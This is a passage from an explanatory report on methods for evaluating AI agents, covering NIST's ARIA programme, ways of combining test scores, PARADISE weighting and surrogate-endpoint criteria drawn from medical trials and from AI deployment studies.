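ARIA also has no measure at the societal layer. Field testing belongs to the interaction layer and ends when the tester completes the questionnaire. One question asks how likely testers are to cook the recommended meal, but nobody checked whether they did, and the answer isn't part of the tree. Schwartz and colleagues left it to future evaluations to examine changes in how an application adapts to a user over the long term. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* mentions workforce effects only as something the programme might examine later.

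NIST plans to try weighting the scores and to calculate their uncertainty. In August 2026, it asked for comments on TEVV-Athlon, a four-stage method that helps organisations design evaluations for their own systems (UMBC, 2026). In September, it published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations.

### Three ways to combine scores

The most familiar method is a weighted sum:

R = Σ w_i × x_i

Here x_i is the score on test i, w_i is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, C scores 4.16. If field testing has a weight of 0.6 and the other two tests 0.2 each, C scores 3.62. If model testing has the 0.6 weight instead, C scores 5.02. The weights also determine how much a change in one score offsets a change in another. With 0.6 on field testing and 0.2 on model testing, a one-point rise in field-test risk cancels out a three-point fall in model-test risk. Evaluators should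 use these weights only if they would accept that trade-off when it is stated explicitly.

An alternative is a rule that good results elsewhere cannot offset a severe failure. The test of humanoid service robots worked this way because it required a pass from both a rule-based check and a judge, so a polite robot that went to the wrong place still failed. The rule has to apply to individual failures before they are averaged, or the average will hide failures like the peanut recipe. It also needs enough tests to be useful. By the 3/n rule, a meal planner that produced no dangerous recipes in 100 sessions could still produce one in about every 33 sessions. Because one wrong annotation could disqualify a good product, someone should check each severe failure by hand.

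The evaluator can also publish a profile, which lists every score separately and gives no total. *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (2026) takes this approach in examining whether more efficient versions of a benchmark lead to the same conclusions as the full one. It reports the size and direction of each change and where it occurs. It gives no overall pass or fail, on the grounds that the acceptable amount of change depends on the application.

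These invented risk scores for three versions of a care robot show how the methods can disagree:

| Version | Misheard requests | User distress | Extra work for carers | Average | Any score above 7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.0 | Yes |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | No |
| Z | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.3 | No |

A buyer who compares averages would pick X, but one who first rejects anything with a score above 7 would pick Z. The profile alone shows that Z is at least as good as Y on every measure, but not whether X or Z is better. Greenberg and colleagues prove more generally that trees with the same structure and rules have a partial order, in which one tree ranks below another only if none of its nodes has a higher value than the matching node in the other. Many pairs of trees can't be ranked this way.

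NIST's position falls between reporting a single total and reporting a profile of separate results. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes the output as a tree, not a single score. Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media & Research that a single number is "often insufficient", and that readers of a tree can look at particular behaviours or at a high-level score (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). But the tree has that score at the top, and some readers will quote only that score.

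For most decisions about agents, the best of the three methods is probably a profile of scores, with a few disqualifying failures chosen before testing starts. It leaves the trade-offs to the people who will live with them. Its drawback is that a busy official may weigh the scores carelessly, which is no better than a formula and harder to check. A weighted sum makes more sense when the scores share a unit, such as when every kind of error costs the company a known amount of money. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, would help with any of these methods. Evaluators using it would explain how they combined their scores, how the total relates to the results for subgroups, and which sources of uncertainty they left out.

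### PARADISE and weights from user satisfaction

In 1997, researchers at AT&T proposed a way to find the weights from data. Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, were comparing telephone agents that gave out train times. One agent confirmed every detail and took a long time. Another confirmed details in passing, which was quicker but led to more mistakes. To decide which was better, they needed to know how much speed was worth in accuracy, and they let users' satisfaction settle it:

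Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ w_i × N(c_i)

κ is the kappa statistic used to check automated judges, here applied to how closely the details exchanged in the call match the correct ones. Each c_i is a cost of the dialogue, such as its length or the number of turns spent repairing misunderstandings. N puts all the measures on the same scale by counting standard deviations from the average:

N(x) = (x − average of x) / standard deviation of x

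To find the weights α and w_i, the evaluator asks people to use the agents and rate their satisfaction, then runs a regression that predicts the ratings from κ and the costs. The formula can then predict satisfaction with new dialogues without another survey.

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with invented data for 16 users. Only task success and repairs turned out to matter, with weights of 0.40 and 0.78, and together they explained 92% of the variation in satisfaction. Agent A, the careful one, was 0.24 standard deviations above average on task success and 0.69 above average on repairs, so its performance was

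0.40 × 0.24 − 0.78 × 0.69 = −0.44

Agent B scored +0.44. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p < 0.07).

B scores higher under the formula, even though it got the details right less often, because the imaginary users disliked repairs more than they valued accuracy. This is the method's main weakness for human-centred evaluation, because a caller may hang up satisfied and discover the mistake only at the station, just as users in the Oxford trial couldn't tell how well they had done. The formula also treats the effects of success and cost as additive, but a quick call that gives the wrong time may be worth nothing.

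PARADISE worked less well on real calls. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a follow-up with 544 dialogues and three systems, for email, voice dialling and train times. Weights fitted to 90% of the dialogues explained about half of the variation in satisfaction in the other 10%. Weights fitted to the email system explained 55% of the variation for the train system and 36% for voice dialling, but weights fitted to new users explained only 4% of the variation among experienced users of the voice-dialling system. Walker and colleagues had warned in 1997 against applying one agent's formula to other agents or tasks. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), evaluators now use PARADISE mostly as a baseline for newer methods, because current chatbots are too complex for it.

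Other researchers tried replacing users' ratings with experts' ratings, which are easier to collect. The 2019 survey reports a correlation of 0.66 between the two and concludes that experts can stand in for users. This correlation means that experts and users tend to like the same dialogues. But a developer needs to know whether a change to the agent that pleases experts will also please users, and the correlation doesn't show this.

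### When a quick measure can stand in for the outcome

Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades, because it can take years to see whether a drug prevents disability or death. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice defined when a surrogate, a measure used in place of the true outcome, is valid. *Informed decision‐making* explains that, under his definition, a test of whether the treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome.

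*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies this to a multiple sclerosis drug, with relapses in the first year as the surrogate and worsening disability over two years as the outcome. It turns the definition into four conditions:

1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
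4. Once the analysis accounts for the surrogate, the treatment has no further effect on the outcome.

With T for the outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, the fourth condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

This means that once you know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they had doesn't help you predict the outcome. Vaccine researchers also look for such surrogates. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* adapts the criteria to test whether a measurement such as an immune response can replace counting cases of disease.

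In this invented example, an AI tutor meets the middle two conditions, but its homework results are still misleading. Without the tutor, half of the students do well on their homework. They average 70 in an exam taken without AI and the others average 50, so the overall average is 60. With the tutor, 80% do well on their homework, but they average only 62 in the exam, and the rest average 48. The tutor improves homework, and students who do well on homework get higher exam marks whether or not they had the tutor. Yet the overall exam average falls slightly, to 59.2. The fourth condition fails because good homework done with the tutor indicates a lower exam mark than good homework done without it. Ding and colleagues describe the general problem, in which AI improves a document but leaves its author understanding less.

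Few surrogates fully meet the fourth condition. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice. The condition can also be too easy to meet if "no further effect" means only that the remaining effect is not statistically significant, because small trials often have too few people to detect one.

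Later methods use different criteria for a surrogate. Principal stratification compares what would happen to the same people with and without the treatment, and requires that the treatment can change the outcome only by changing the surrogate. The meta-analytic approach combines many trials and checks whether those with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. This approach suits agents better than drugs in one respect, because a company that updates its agent every month could accumulate comparisons quickly. The company would still have to measure the true outcome for enough updates to find out whether the surrogate tracks it.

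### An agreement and two clashes

In the crash records of Waymo's driverless taxis, a quick measure agrees with the final outcome. Crashes that set off an airbag, which reflect how the cars drive, were 82% rarer per mile than among human drivers. Crashes that caused death or serious injury, which are a matter of public safety, were 95% rarer. The first three conditions seem to hold, since both measures improve with the change of driver and crashes violent enough to set off an airbag are more likely to hurt someone.

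The fourth condition probably fails, though in a reassuring direction. If airbag crashes captured the whole difference, Waymo's cars would have had about ten crashes with a death or serious injury, 18% of the 58 expected from human drivers. They had three, and chance would produce three or fewer less than 1% of the time. The crashes may have been milder, or the many empty taxis may have left fewer people to injure. Airbag crashes therefore showed the direction of the effect correctly but understated its size. These figures come from comparing different drivers on roughly matched roads, not from a randomised trial, so they are weaker evidence about a surrogate than medical researchers would want.

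In the Oxford trial, the results from the technical and interaction layers conflict, since the models were far better at naming conditions alone than people were with their help. The score without users fails the third condition as a surrogate for choosing between the models, because the model that did best alone was not clearly best with people. A comparison of only three models is weak evidence, but the medical exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results.

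What matters most to a health service is whether patients do better with a chatbot than without one. A benchmark score can't be a surrogate for that comparison, because a control group that uses a search engine has no model to score. Benchmarks can at best stand in for comparisons between agents. ARIA's model testing has the same limit, and better prompts won't remove it.

In the coding studies, measures of developers' work conflict with measures of software use. Commits rose far more than releases, and downloads of new Android apps stayed flat. Before AI, developers who wrote more code probably released more software, so the number of commits may once have been a reasonable surrogate. AI tools raised commits directly by making code easier to produce, but did much less for the reviewing, design and demand that turn code into something people use. The first condition also fails, since the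 app store data show no clear improvement in the final outcome. Any target that an agent can reach directly, such as messages sent or tickets closed, can fail in the same way.

### Real and apparent conflicts

Two results conflict only if they measure the same outcome, for the same version of an agent, among similar people at about the same time, and still differ by more than chance. Many of the disagreements between studies of agents don't meet this description:

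| Results that seem to conflict | What differs |
|---|---|
| Loneliness fell with the robot BOCCO emo but not with the Replika chatbot | The people, the agent (human operators or software) and the comparison (no robot or word games) |
| In the MIT and OpenAI trial, heavier users were lonelier, but the assigned type of chatbot had no significant effect | The comparison: people chose how much to use it, and chance decided which type they got |
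| AI slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025 and may have sped them up later | The date, and with it the tools and the tasks that programmers were willing to submit |
| Young Americans lost ground in exposed jobs, while average pay in Denmark hardly changed | The outcome, the groups compared and the date |

Chance has to be ruled out first, and comparing "significant" with "not significant" is a poor way to do it. The null result with Replika, for example, is compatible with a small benefit from a similar agent. A better method is to put an interval around the difference:

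difference ± 1.96 × √(SE_1² + SE_2²)

SE is the standard error, about a quarter of the width of a 95% interval. In METR's first trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). In its second, the returning programmers took about 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The difference is 37 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 67 if the trials are treated as independent. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, even though the second result was not significant by itself. But the trials don't contradict each other, because the tools and tasks had changed.

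By this standard, the two clashes above are not real conflicts either. A model's knowledge and its user's decision are different outcomes, as are commits and downloads, so both results in each pair can be correct. The mistake is to assume that one predicts the other. Most clashes between layers come from this mistake, and the practical response is to find the step where the prediction fails, as the Oxford team did by reading the conversations.

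Results from simulated users can conflict with results from people. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients named a relevant condition far more often than people did, although both groups had the same cases, three models and standard for a correct answer. When this happens, an evaluator should believe the human results, because the simulation was only meant to predict them.

ARIA's application C can't be classified yet. Its model-testing and field-testing scores are based partly on the same questions, but the prompts were different, and without uncertainty intervals the difference in scores could be due to chance. NIST could learn more by swapping the prompts, so that people work through the eight scripted requests in a normal conversation and the engineer runs the field testers' own requests as a script. If C did badly on the scripted requests even when people typed them, the content of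 the requests would be the likely cause. If it did badly whenever the prompts arrived one at a time, the problem would be how C handles automated testing, which would matter much less to someone using it to plan dinner.
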